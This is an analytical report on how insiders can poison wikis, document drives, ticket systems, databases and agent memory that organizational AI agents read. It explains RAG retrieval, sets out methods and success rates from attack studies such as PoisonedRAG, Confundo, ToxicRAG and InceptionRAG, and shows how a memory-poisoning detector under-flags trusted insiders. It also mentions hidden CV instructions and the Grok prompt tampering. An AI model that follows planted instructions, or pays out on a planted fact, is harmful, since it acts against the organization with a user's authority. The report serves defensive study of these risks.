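# How insiders with write access can manipulate an organization's AI agents through shared knowledge stores

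## What organizational AI agents read and who can write it

Many organizations connect language models to their own wikis, document drives, code repositories and databases so that staff can ask questions and get answers drawn from internal material. A shared knowledge store is a store that many people can edit and that AI software reads. Poisoning means adding or changing stored content so that an AI system reading it gives the result an attacker wants. Insiders, meaning employees, contractors or partners who use their legitimate access to harm the organization, are well placed to do this because editing the store is often part of their job. Anyone using a compromised account, meaning an insider's account that someone else has taken over, has the same permissions.

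Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant inside Word, PowerPoint and other office programs, is one example of such a system. According to Microsoft, Copilot searches the emails, chats and documents that the user has permission to open, adds what it finds to the user's prompt, and sends the result to a language model. Microsoft calls this step grounding. It bases the answer on the organization's files, so the answer can be no more reliable than those files.

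### From a stored page to an answer

Suppose an accounts clerk asks the company assistant which bank account a printing supplier uses. The standard way to answer is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which researchers at Facebook introduced in 2020. The system first fetches relevant passages from a store, then gives them to the model to use in its answer.

Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, set out the steps. Long before the clerk's question arrives, software cuts every document into short passages. The length is a compromise, since a long passage buries its main point and a very short one loses its sense. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When the clerk asks the question, the same kind of model turns it into a vector *q*,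 and a component called the retriever compares *q* with the vector *p* of each passage. A common measure is cosine similarity:

$$\text{sim}(q,p) = \frac{q \cdot p}{\|q\|\,\|p\|}$$

The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. The retriever keeps the *k* highest-scoring passages, often after a slower, more accurate model has reordered the top candidates. Many current systems combine this vector search with keyword search. The program then puts the selected passages, the clerk's question and the developer's instructions into one text, called the context, and the language model writes its answer from it.

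Every score in this procedure measures only how closely a passage matches the question, not whether the passage is true or who wrote it. A page that names the right supplier but gives the wrong account number can therefore score as well as the correct page.

An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as search, email or code execution, to carry out a task. If the clerk tells an agent to pay this month's invoices, the model decides what to look up, reads the result, perhaps searches again because of something in it, and then makes the payments. Its searches don't have to rely on similarity. *Oracle Poisoning* (Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that sent exact queries to a database of 42 million entries describing a large codebase. The agents connected to it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking agents to tools and data. An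 exact query returns any record that matches, so a false record doesn't have to outrank others to be retrieved.

The other difference is that a clerk might notice a wrong account number, while an agent that reads it may send the money before anyone notices. Some agents can also write to the stores they read. Atlassian's connector for its wiki and ticket system, for example, lets an agent create pages and tickets, so text that one agent reads can end up on a page that another agent reads later.

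### Who can edit each store

Access depends heavily on a product's default settings and on whether an administrator has changed them. Confluence, a widely used company wiki, is open by default because Atlassian thinks it works best when everyone can take part, according to the company's *Use permissions and restrictions*. Administrators could also miss that a restriction on viewing a page carries down to the pages beneath it but a restriction on editing does not, as Atlassian's *Change who can find content and what they can do with it* explains. Restricting who can edit the front page of a finance handbook therefore leaves its subpages as open to editing as they were.

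SharePoint, Microsoft's document drive, can hold back a change until someone approves it, but a library owner has to turn this on. Readers see the earlier document while the new one is pending, according to Microsoft's *Plan document versioning, content approval, and check-out controls in SharePoint*, which covers the version of SharePoint that organizations run on their own servers. Editing rights come from group membership, and members of an ordinary team site can edit by default.

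Code has a stronger tradition of review. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that a team can require approvals before a change joins a protected branch (the official line of the code), and can require someone other than the last contributor to approve the latest version. These requirements are also optional settings. Unlike these other stores, a ticket system may take text from people outside the organization. Atlassian's *Managing access to your service project* describes an option that lets anyone submit requests by email or through the web portal.

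Agent memory, where an agent saves notes for later tasks, is the newest kind of store. GitHub's Copilot Memory, for example, records facts about a code repository, such as how to build the software.

| Store | Who can usually write to it | Review before an agent can read the edit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiki (Confluence) | Anyone, unless an administrator narrows it | None by default; a change history allows reversal later | Atlassian |
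| Document drive (SharePoint) | Site members; everyone in the organization if the site is "Public" | Only where a library owner has turned on approval | Microsoft, Microsoft |
| Code repository (GitHub) | People with write permission | Only where the team requires it; administrators are exempt by default | GitHub |
| Ticket system (Jira) | Staff and customers; optionally anyone | None; the request arrives as its author wrote it | Atlassian |
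| Database behind an agent's tools | Any signed-in user, where the tools share one database session | None in the design under test | Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues |
| Agent memory (Copilot Memory) | The agent itself, during work by users with write permission | No human approval; software checks each fact against the code it cites | GitHub |

Databases usually have careful permissions, but Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues describe a weakness in how the agent connects to the database. The agent's tools all use one shared session, which does not distinguish between users, so a person who should only be able to query the data can also change it.

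Memory poses a different problem because people can influence it without editing it directly. Copilot can pick up facts even from proposed changes that the team closed without accepting, although GitHub relies on the check against current code to stop those facts from having any effect. Microsoft's *Use memory with agents in VS Code* advises keeping reviewed team requirements in version-controlled project documents, which implies that memory is unsuitable for important rules. In an experiment described in *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface*, Ahn and Chang (2026) got false guidance into the shared memory of a team of cooperating agents through one agent's ordinary contributions, without direct access to the memory.

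### The confused deputy

Computer security calls this the confused deputy problem. A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone tricks into using its authority for a person who lacks that authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) introduced the term with a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translates source code into a form a machine can run, kept a file of usage statistics, so staff gave it permission to write in its own directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in that directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

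Hardy concluded that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", its own and the user's, and could not specify which to use for a particular file. He also noticed that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong when somebody later widened the compiler's permissions. His remedy was a capability, a token that identifies one file and carries the right to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not give it one for a file that the user could not write to.

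In a hypothetical case, a marketing contractor can edit the supplier page on the company wiki but cannot make payments. The contractor changes the printing firm's bank details on that page. When the accounts clerk later tells an agent to pay the outstanding invoices, the agent looks up the details and sends the money to the new account. The agent acts with the clerk's authority to pay, but the contractor has decided where the money goes. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes Copilot in the same role as this agent, with an untrusted employee as the attacker. Outsiders can also plant text through support tickets. Willison (2025) relayed a demonstration by the security firm Cato in which an outsider's ticket contained instructions aimed at the AI. When an employee used an AI tool on the ticket, the tool followed those instructions with the employee's privileges.

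Hardy's compiler could be repaired, but David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that language models can be. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, he points out that a database can keep commands and data apart, whereas a language model only predicts the next piece of text from everything in its context. He says this makes the model "inherently confusable" and concludes that designers should limit what a misled model can do rather than hope to make it impossible to mislead.

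### Who may read and who may change

Confidentiality concerns who may read information, while integrity concerns who may change it. Commercial assistants make firm promises about confidentiality. Microsoft, for example, states that Copilot never draws on data the signed-in user has no permission to see. That promise doesn't protect the clerk in the example, because the clerk is allowed to read the supplier page. Copilot could apply every read permission correctly and still pass on the contractor's false account number.

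A little notation shows how wide the gap is. Let *R(p)* be the people who may read passage *p*, and *W(p)* the people who may write it. An assistant that respects permissions answers user *u* only from passages where *u* belongs to *R(p)*. Since the retriever might select any of those, the people in a position to influence the answer are

$$\bigcup_{p\,:\,u \in R(p)} W(p)$$

or, in words, everyone who can write anything that *u* can read. The group includes anyone able to create a new document and share it with *u*. It also grows with seniority. A director with access to every department's files is exposed to edits from every department, while a new recruit who can open three folders is exposed to the people who write in those three. A control for integrity would have to look at the other set, *W(p)*, for instance through integrity labels, marks that record how far a piece of data can be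 trusted given who was able to change it.

### Planted instructions, planted facts and training data

An attacker can plant either instructions or false facts in a store. Planting instructions for the model to follow is known in the wider literature as indirect prompt injection. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV directing the recruiter's AI to approve the application. A planted fact, like the contractor's account number, is a false statement that contains no instruction, and it works because the agent treats it as true. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues stress that in their attacks the agent reasons correctly throughout but reaches a wrong conclusion because the data are wrong.

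Planted commands and false facts require different defences. A filter can look for a command addressed to an AI on a supplier page, because it is out of place there. A false account number looks just like a true one, and only comparing it with another record will expose it. Commands are harder to filter in company documents such as procedures pages, which tell staff what to do and who must approve it. Agents are supposed to follow these pages, and a filter strict enough to remove every instruction would remove most of the handbook.

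Both kinds of planting differ from poisoning a model's training data, which alters the examples the model learns from and so changes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. An attacker has to do this before training, and undoing the damage may require training the model again. Poisoning a store doesn't change the weights and can take effect as soon as the system indexes the edited page. The organization can remove the source by correcting that page, if somebody finds it.

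Researchers have studied how to attack knowledge stores far more than how to protect them. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 135 studies published up to April 2026 by their main contribution. Of these, 42 mainly presented attacks that poison the stored knowledge, and only 4 mainly presented defenses of the store itself, such as tracking provenance (who created or changed an item, when, and from what source).

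### What an insider has that an outsider lacks

An attacker first needs permission to write to the store. An insider could sign in to the database that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues attacked, while an outsider would have had to trick an employee into running a query or compromise the process that feeds data in. But programs on an employee's computer may pick up saved login tokens, which would give an intruder on that machine the employee's rights.

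Insiders also know what their colleagues ask and how their documents look. Of the 64 attack studies in Xu and colleagues' survey, 33 assume the attacker has a target fixed in advance, usually a known question. An outsider has to guess the target, but someone who sits near the accounts team knows which suppliers it pays every month and what it calls them. Knowing the house style helps too. *Oracle Poisoning* argues that official-sounding names make agents more inclined to believe an entry, and the first step of its attack was to study the database's naming conventions so that the false entries could follow them.

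An insider can usually also use the assistant itself, and can ask it the target question before and after an edit to see whether the answer changes. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues made checking a standard step, querying the database to confirm that the false entries turned up where an agent would find them. An outsider without access can't test planted content this way.

Security software may give insiders a further advantage by assigning them more trust. *MemSentry* (2026) presents a detector for poisoned agent memory whose risk score depends partly on the trust level assigned to the writer. A verified insider gets full trust (*T* = 1), which makes one part of the score zero because it is multiplied by (1 − *T*). In 1,000 simulated scenarios, no insider's write scored high enough for automatic quarantine. The fallback was human review, but the share of operations sent to a reviewer depended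 on which of four text classifiers the detector used. When the insider had authority over every component, the detector sent 91% of the operations that needed review to a reviewer with the best classifier and under 3% with the worst.

However, an insider who edits a wiki or code repository usually leaves their name in its history. An attacker who uses a compromised account avoids this, because the history shows the account owner's name instead.

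## Insiders and the cases on record

A page history shows which account made an edit, but not why. The editor of a false supplier page may have meant to steal, copied an old number by mistake, acted under threat, or been an intruder using someone else's account. Research on insider threats covers all four, although most of it concerns stolen files and wrecked systems rather than altered documents.

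### Definitions and types

CERT, a group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has studied insiders since 2001. Its handbook, *Common Sense Guide* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021), defines insider threat as the potential for someone who "has or had authorized access" to an organization's critical assets to use that access in a way that could harm it, whether maliciously or not. This includes former staff. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, uses a broader definition. It counts anyone with authorized access to an organization's resources, or knowledge of them, as an insider, so it would include a person who can't edit the wiki but knows which pages the accounts team relies on.

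Malicious insiders act for personal gain or out of a grievance. CISA separates them from careless insiders, who either ignore a rule they know (negligence) or make a mistake. The distinction hardly affects an AI agent, which will use the account number on the supplier page whether an employee pasted in an outdated one or a thief put in a new one. Unlike watching for suspicious employees, checking the number against another record would catch the mistake as well as the theft.

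Some insiders work with outsiders. CISA calls these threats collusive and uses the term mainly for criminals who recruit an employee, but an outsider can also blackmail one. An outsider who compromises an account doesn't need its owner's cooperation. The owner may only have clicked a link in a fraudulent email. In SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), Rex Booth, chief information security officer at the identity-security firm SailPoint, says it is "incredibly difficult" to tell malice from a mistake or a stolen account when someone uses legitimate credentials.

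Official guidance does not yet address employees who mislead AI agents. CISA published a revised Insider Threat Mitigation Guide on September 9, 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported. According to SecureWorld, the guide's new material on AI covers people using AI to deceive employees, but not the agents that organizations run.

### How often insiders misuse their access

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which covers security incidents from many contributing organizations, attributes 3% of breaches to privilege misuse, down from 7% in the 2025 edition and 8% in 2024. Privilege misuse means that people deliberately used the access their employer gave them in ways the employer did not intend.

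The fall looks much smaller in absolute numbers. Verizon counted 854 breaches of this kind in the 2024 edition, under *Privilege Misuse*, and 766 in the 2026 edition. The share dropped mainly because the total grew to 22,625 breaches, the most Verizon has analysed. Verizon also attributes some of the decline to changes in who contributes data and how well they can detect malicious insiders.

Much of this misuse isn't malicious either. Convenience was a motive in 60% of the 2026 misuse breaches, money in 33%, and espionage and grudges in 4% each. In a typical convenience case, an employee emails company data to a personal account to work from home.

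None of these figures measures sabotage of data. Verizon defines a breach as an incident in which someone sees or takes confidential information, so the 766 breaches would not include an employee who changed a supplier's bank details without exposing anything. That case could appear only among the other 375 misuse incidents, about 1% of the 31,861 incidents of every kind. The recorded cases of pure tampering by insiders therefore number at most 375. Verizon reports harm to integrity in 64% of incidents, but that category includes phishing and the installation of malicious software, so it doesn't show how often anyone alters a document.

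Verizon counts an intruder using a compromised account as an external attacker, so these cases are not in its insider figures. In finance, for example, 15% of breaches began with credential abuse. An estimate of how many people might poison a shared knowledge store would have to add such cases to the insider figures, though most of those intruders were probably after something else.

Surveys of organizations produce far larger numbers. Research cited by SecureWorld found that 77% of organizations had lost data through insiders in the previous 18 months. This is consistent with Verizon's figure because the survey counts organizations rather than breaches, and an organization is included if it lost even a single file. A 2017 survey asked which insider incidents were most common, and the top four answers, listed by Gardner and colleagues, all involve exposed or compromised records.

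### Motives, warning signs and timing

Insiders who sabotage computer systems tend to be administrators, database specialists or programmers with privileged access, according to *The CERT Guide to Insider Threats*. Their usual motive is revenge for something that went wrong at work. CISA lists missed promotions, missed bonuses and dismissal among typical grievances. *The CERT Guide* finds no demographic profile for malicious insiders, who include men and women of different ages, both married and single.

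Because grievances often follow specific events, insider risk is higher at some times than at others. CISA's revised guide has new advice on the period around a hostile departure. Verizon recommends reviewing the recent activity of anyone with access to very sensitive data who resigns or is dismissed, and reports that this simple check has caught numerous breaches. Working conditions also seem to matter, since Gardner and colleagues report that misbehaviour is less common where staff feel the organization supports them.

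This research draws on a narrow set of cases. The Software Engineering Institute's *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats* explains that it began with 150 cases from critical infrastructure in the United States between 1996 and 2002. CERT's collection now holds more than 3,000, but it includes only cases in which a court convicted the insider or found them liable. The findings therefore describe people who were caught doing something serious enough to bring to court.

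Grievance is probably also relevant to quiet document edits, since it concerns people rather than technology. The technical profile does not apply, because changing a wiki page takes no special skill or privilege. Verizon's figures on misuse are more relevant here. Ordinary users were responsible in 54% of cases, although that figure is based on only 89 breaches.

The timing seen in the recorded cases is also relevant to shared knowledge stores, but closing an employee's account on the last day only prevents further edits. The earlier ones stay in place, and an agent may go on reading them for years. A review at departure would have to cover what the person wrote as well as what they downloaded.

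The biggest difference may be the insider's purpose. CISA's examples of sabotage include damaging equipment and deleting code to stop normal operations, which colleagues notice quickly. A false account number in a shared knowledge store is useful to the insider only while nobody notices it. Planting one is therefore closer to fraud than to revenge, and a contented employee with debts might be a more likely culprit than an angry administrator.

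Coercion is harder to assess. One of Verizon's contributors, which monitors almost 270,000 work computers, found that about 1 in 500 employees had used them to open extremist, exploitative or similarly compromising material. A blackmailer could use that against them, but the figure doesn't measure how many employees have given in to such pressure.

### The unauthorized change to Grok

The clearest case of someone with access altering a working AI system occurred at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, whose chatbot Grok answers questions on the social network X. On May 14, 2025, Grok began replying to unrelated questions, such as why business software is hard to replace, with comments about "white genocide" in South Africa.

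According to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced in full, someone made an unauthorized change at about 3:15 that morning to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every question. The change, which bypassed xAI's review process for prompt changes, directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company did not disclose who made the change, how they avoided the review, or what the new text was.

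xAI's promise of new measures to ensure that "xAI employees can't modify the prompt without review" suggests that an employee made the change. Grok's answers to users also attributed it to a "rogue employee", but they aren't evidence, because a language model has no independent information about who edited its prompt and would have been drawing on the same public discussion as everyone else. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes an earlier prompt change, in February 2025, that an xAI co-founder blamed on an employee acting without approval.

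Users discovered the problem because the replies were public and wildly off topic. xAI responded by publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, promising further checks on changes, and setting up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. Two months later, lawmakers were still asking which checks xAI had put in place (U.S. Senate, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

Like a wiki page, a prompt is part of the model's context, so the case shows how directly one person's edit can change what an AI system tells thousands of others. It is a poor guide to detecting a false wiki page, because every user received the altered prompt, whatever they asked about. A false page about a supplier comes up only when somebody asks about that supplier, and the answer looks normal. Most companies also can't publish their internal wikis for outsiders to inspect, as xAI did with its prompts.

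### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern in August 2024 for interfering with the training of AI models. The intern was a doctoral student on its advertising technology team. ByteDance confirmed the dismissal in October after rumours spread on Chinese social media, and reported the intern to their university and to industry associations, as Chen wrote in the *South China Morning Post*.

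Accounts differ on what access the intern used. Mo and Goh (2024), reporting for Reuters, cite an internal memo alleging "code manipulation and unauthorized modifications". Cybersecurity Help's *ByteDance fires intern for allegedly sabotaging internal AI model* describes unauthorized access to the company's language-model infrastructure. The intern may therefore have misused ordinary permissions or gone beyond them. ByteDance has not explained which review should have stopped the changes.

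It is also unclear how the company traced them. According to a report by the Chinese outlet Jiemian, relayed by Cybersecurity Help, ByteDance's machine-learning team had trouble pinpointing the source of the disruption. This is understandable, because training runs fail for many innocent reasons and a team will normally look for a bug before suspecting sabotage.

The reported motive fits the older research on sabotage. Quinn's *ByteDance Sacks Intern After AI Interference* reports that the intern was apparently dissatisfied with how the company allocated its resources. Rumours put the damage at millions of dollars and more than 8,000 graphics processors, which ByteDance called "seriously exaggerated". In an October statement quoted by Futurism, the company said the interference was limited to one team's research project and did not affect its large models. Yet the following month it sued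 the former intern for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million), in a suit that Mo and Goh describe as concerning its infrastructure for training large language models. Marketing-Interactive's *ByteDance sues former intern for US$1.1m over code attack on model training* reports that ByteDance also asked for a public apology and that a Beijing court accepted the case. ByteDance's claims against the former intern remain allegations.

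This was interference with training, not with a document store. But if the allegations are right, the damage looked like an ordinary malfunction to the specialists who ran the system, as it would with a planted fact.

### Workers hired under false identities

Contractors and remote staff often get the same editing rights as everyone else, which assumes that the employer knows who they are. North Korean IT workers have shown that this assumption can be wrong. Verizon describes how they apply for remote jobs under stolen identities, pass the technical interviews, and work through "laptop farms", where local accomplices keep the company's computers running so that the workers seem to be in the right country. Some employers considered these workers among their best new recruits before learning who they were.

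Verizon estimates that the scheme used about 15,000 stolen identities, with each worker typically using three to five at a time. That would mean 3,000 to 5,000 workers. Verizon says only "the low thousands" and stresses the uncertainty, since employers don't have to disclose that they hired such a worker.

As far as anyone has shown, most of these workers wanted the salary. Some in the industry suspect that they also help North Korean state hackers get in, but Verizon could not substantiate this, and it reports no case of a worker planting false content for an AI agent. They matter here because their jobs give them write access. Programmers can change code, and the workers have lately moved into human resources and marketing, where staff write the policies and product pages that a company's AI assistant reads. Because these workers use other people's identities, the edit history of such a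 page would name someone who had never worked at the company.

### What AI developers do about determined insiders

Companies that build AI models face partly the same problem, and they have more to lose from insiders than most companies. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, who worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, warn in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) that employees could misuse, steal or maliciously modify models before release. An insider might poison the next model's training data or corrupt its safety tests. They expect such changes to be hard to detect and to compound as later models build on earlier ones.

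They propose that developers report regularly on an insider's means, motive and opportunity. Means covers how much a model adds to what the person could do with public tools. Evidence on motive includes vetting procedures and records of past security violations. For opportunity, a developer would state how many people have each level of access, what it monitors, and how it prevents misuse. A business that only uses AI agents could apply the opportunity part by counting the people who can write to each store its agents read.

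Regulation is moving in this direction, but with little detail. California and New York require the largest developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, and the EU's code of practice asks its signatories to protect against insider threats. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to withstand malicious actors "either internal or external". Delaney and colleagues still see reporting on insiders as a gap in current industry practice. They want developers to send these reports to regulators confidentially, because a published list of defences would help insiders plan around them.

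Because of that secrecy, other organizations can't learn from what the developers find. Public discussion also tends to focus on leaks. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reported that researchers called for tighter limits on employees' access to sensitive information after an alleged bugging attempt at OpenAI. Such limits protect secrets, but they don't stop an employee with authorized access from writing something false.

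### Has an employee done this to a document store?

None of these is a confirmed case of an employee editing a wiki or document drive to steer an agent. At xAI, someone changed the developer's own instructions, at ByteDance the alleged target was training, and the North Korean workers seem mainly to have collected their pay. The attack may be rare, or it may go unrecognized.

Insider manipulation of agents through shared knowledge stores is probably rare. Few employees abuse their access, and most of those in Verizon's data wanted convenience or money. Someone who wants money can often steal data or submit a false expense claim, which is simpler than predicting what an agent will retrieve. The page history also deters insiders because it records who made each edit.

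Existing records would hardly capture this kind of attack. Verizon's count of breaches excludes cases that involve only tampering, and CERT's collection includes only cases with a court judgment. Before either rule mattered, someone would have to notice a wrong answer, trace it to a page, and decide that the page was deliberately false. Most people would assume that the AI had made a mistake or that the page was out of date. If, for illustration, organizations noticed one attack in three, recognized a third of those as deliberate, and made a third of those public, outsiders would hear about one attack in 27.

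The lack of a case in these records is weak evidence that the attack doesn't happen, and it isn't evidence that the attack is common. The low rate of known insider misuse makes a large number of hidden cases unlikely, but a modest number of unrecognized cases would be consistent with the figures.

A milder version may well be more common, because it requires no wish to do harm. For example, two teams might have competing software tools in a company where staff ask an assistant which tool to use. One team could write a page that closely matches the question, calls its own tool the standard choice, and leaves out the tool's faults. The assistant would then find the page and pass on the recommendation.

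The team was authorized to write the page and may believe what it wrote. A colleague who opened the page would see who wrote it and allow for some bias, but an assistant's summary can make the same sentence sound like company policy. Ordinary salesmanship becomes manipulation once the team writes things for the assistant that it would not want colleagues to read. Short of that, it is hard to call anyone involved an insider threat. CERT's closest category is misuse of authorized access, and few managers would apply it to an employee who had only oversold a project.

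## How a planted document gets retrieved

An insider might post a false account number to steal money or write a page promoting their team's tool, but either page affects an answer only if the retriever selects it. In most experiments, the model reads between three and ten passages from a store that may hold millions.

### The two conditions

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) formalized this problem and introduced the method that most later attacks build on. A planted text must rank among the top *k* passages for the attacker's chosen question (the retrieval condition) and, once in the context, lead the model to give the attacker's answer (the generation condition).

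Let $D$ be the store, $Q_1, \dots, Q_M$ the target questions, $a_1, \dots, a_M$ the answers the attacker wants, and $\Gamma$ the set of planted texts. Write $E(Q; D)$ for the *k* texts in $D$ with the highest similarity scores for question $Q$. The attacker then looks for the planted texts that achieve

$$\max_{\Gamma}\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{LLM}(Q_i;\, E(Q_i; D \cup \Gamma)) = a_i\big]$$

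The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The expression is the attack success rate, the share of target questions to which the model gives the attacker's answer after reading the top *k* passages from the poisoned store.

A text can meet one of these conditions and fail the other. For example, a text that merely repeats the question will rank very high but contains no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each planted text from two parts, $P = S \oplus I$, where $\oplus$ means joining them end to end. $I$ is a passage of about 30 words that asserts the false answer. The attacker has another language model write it, then checks what a model answers when shown only that passage. $S$ is meant to get the text retrieved. An attacker who knows nothing about the retriever (the "black-box" setting) uses the question itself as $S$, since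 no other text resembles the question more closely. An attacker who has the retriever's parameters (the "white-box" setting) can use an algorithm to adjust the words of $S$ and raise the score.

Tests with each part alone confirmed that both conditions matter. When the planted text contained only the question, the retriever selected almost every copy, but the attack succeeded for only 2–6% of questions. When it contained only the false passage, the success rate ranged from 57% to 100%, depending on the dataset.

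For the main experiment, Zou and colleagues took 100 questions from each of three public collections: Natural Questions and HotpotQA, whose passages come from Wikipedia, and MS-MARCO, whose passages come from the web. They planted five texts per question and set *k* to 5. With Google's PaLM 2 as the language model, the black-box attack succeeded for 97% of the targets on Natural Questions (2,681,468 genuine passages), 99% on HotpotQA (5.2 million) and 91% on MS-MARCO (8.8 million). These figures count any reply containing the false answer as a success. When the researchers read the replies to check them, the rate for GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%.

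The system retrieved a planted text for only 0.3% of 1,000 other questions, and none of the answers changed. Employees who never ask the target question would therefore have no chance to notice the attack.

The 97% success rate depends heavily on the number of planted texts. Five planted texts can fill all five places in the context, and in this experiment they nearly always did, so the context contained little genuine evidence. Zou and colleagues also varied how many of the five texts were planted. On Natural Questions, success was 48% with one planted text, 76% with two, 84% with three, 90% with four and 100% with five. Across the three collections, one planted text out of five succeeded 44–54% of the time, which is a better starting estimate than 97% for an insider who adds a single page.

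### A worked example

Suppose a contractor has added a page about the company's printing supplier with a false account number. The accounts clerk then asks which bank account the company uses for that supplier, and the retriever returns five passages.

| Passage | Similarity | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted page: the printing supplier's bank details | 0.84 | – | 1 |
| How to pay a supplier's invoice | 0.79 | 1 | 2 |
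| Summary of the printing contract | 0.76 | 2 | 3 |
| How to change a supplier's bank details | 0.75 | 3 | 4 |
| Minutes of a meeting on printing costs | 0.73 | 4 | 5 |
| List of all suppliers, with the correct account | 0.71 | 5 | 6 |

The list of suppliers scores lowest because most of it concerns other companies. It ranked fifth before the edit, but the planted page pushes everything down one place and the list drops out of the top five. The five passages the model now reads contain only one account number, which is false, and the model has nothing to compare it with. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) treats this displacement of genuine evidence as a separate harm because it happens before the model follows any instruction.

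The planted page didn't need to be the best match. If $\tau$ is the *k*-th highest score among the genuine passages, the retriever selects a planted page *p* for a question *q* whenever

$$\text{sim}(q,p) > \tau$$

Here $\tau$ is 0.71, so a planted page scoring 0.72 would have removed the list just as effectively.

A small change in the genuine documents' scores would have changed the outcome. If the list had scored 0.77, it would have stayed in the context and the meeting minutes would have dropped out. The model would then have read two different account numbers and might have chosen the right one, mentioned both, or asked the clerk to check.

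### Text that survives document processing

In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argued that earlier attacks are less effective in practice than their reported results suggest, for two reasons. Real systems split documents into passages, and a split in the middle of a planted text can separate the part that gets it retrieved from the part that misleads the model. Users also rarely phrase a question exactly as the attacker expected.

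The researchers trained a model to write the planted texts. They started from Qwen3-0.6b, a very small open model, and rewarded it when its text resembled the target question in wording and meaning and when a stand-in language model gave the false answer after reading the text. To make the texts work even when cut into pieces, they split each one at a random point during training and scored the more effective half. To make them work when the question is rephrased, they scored each text against several versions of the question. The attacker in this setting never queries the target system and knows nothing about its design.

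In the tests, the target system split documents into passages of 128 tokens (words or parts of words) and gave the language model the top three. The attacker planted one text of about 31 words per question. On questions about the Harry Potter books, with Llama3-8b as the language model, Confundo succeeded 88% of the time and the next-best attack 54%. Rephrasing the questions lowered Confundo's success rate by 7% and the other methods' rates by 40–50%. Without the part of its training that dealt with document processing, Confundo's success rate fell from 88% to 59%. Its success rate was similar across several language models, at 86–92%, including Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

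Cutting and rephrasing weaken a naive attack, but an attacker can plan for them. Doing so may make the text look less natural to people. A sample that Hu and colleagues printed makes the same claim three times in slightly different words, which a coworker reading the page would probably find odd.

### One or two pages instead of five

Planting five pages about one supplier would attract attention in most companies, but two attacks from 2026 use fewer. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted one document per question, written as a news story. Each document acknowledges the accepted answer, describes invented events that supposedly overturned it, and attributes the new answer to several authorities. Across four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the attack's success rates were 86–91% on Natural Questions, 74–80% on HotpotQA and 61–63% on MS-MARCO.

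*InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) uses two passages that mislead only in combination. In the paper's example, one passage says that Argentina won the 2016 Olympic tournament, and the other says that the same team won both that tournament and the 2018 World Cup. Neither states that Argentina won the World Cup (France did), but a model that reads both may draw that conclusion. The attacker also adds short tags that present the passages as authoritative and tell the model how to combine them. The attack succeeded for 88.0% of questions on Natural Questions, 90.3% on HotpotQA and 83.3% on MS-MARCO when Gemini 2.0 Flash answered using ten passages retrieved from the full collections.

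Both teams also ran the PoisonedRAG method with their own, smaller number of planted texts. On Natural Questions the results were as follows.

| Method | Planted texts per question | Genuine passages in the store | Passages retrieved | Success rate | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 5 | 2,681,468 | 5 | 97% | Zou and colleagues |
| PoisonedRAG | 2 | 2,681,468 | 10 | 32% | Zhang and colleagues |
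| PoisonedRAG | 1 | 115–127 | 5 | 30–46% | Lu and colleagues |
| ToxicRAG | 1 | 115–127 | 5 | 86–91% | Lu and colleagues |
| InceptionRAG | 2 | 2,681,468 | 10 | 88% | Zhang and colleagues |

PoisonedRAG's success rate falls by more than half when its planted texts can no longer fill the context. The two newer methods seem to make up for this with more persuasive text. In Lu and colleagues' tests on Natural Questions, a planted text ranked first for 90% of questions under PoisonedRAG and only 47% under ToxicRAG. ToxicRAG still misled the models far more often, and its planted text only had to rank somewhere in the top five to do so.

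The ToxicRAG figures are weak evidence about retrieval from a large store. For Natural Questions, the index held 115–127 genuine passages and 100 planted ones, so nearly half the passages were planted. MS-MARCO was a harder test, with 9,139 genuine passages. The retriever selected a planted text for only 66% of its questions, and the attack succeeded only slightly less often, which suggests that retrieval was the main obstacle. The results are also noisy, since a separate run with the same model, retriever and nominal settings had a success rate of 71% on Natural Questions instead of 88%.

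InceptionRAG was tested on the full collections, and the retriever found both passages for at least 95% of questions. But the attack relies on its tags. Without them, its success rate fell to 42% on Natural Questions, 66% on HotpotQA and 40% on MS-MARCO, and PoisonedRAG did better on the last two with the same number of texts. Some of the tags are in effect planted instructions that would look out of place on a supplier page.

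### Why keyword search stopped some attacks

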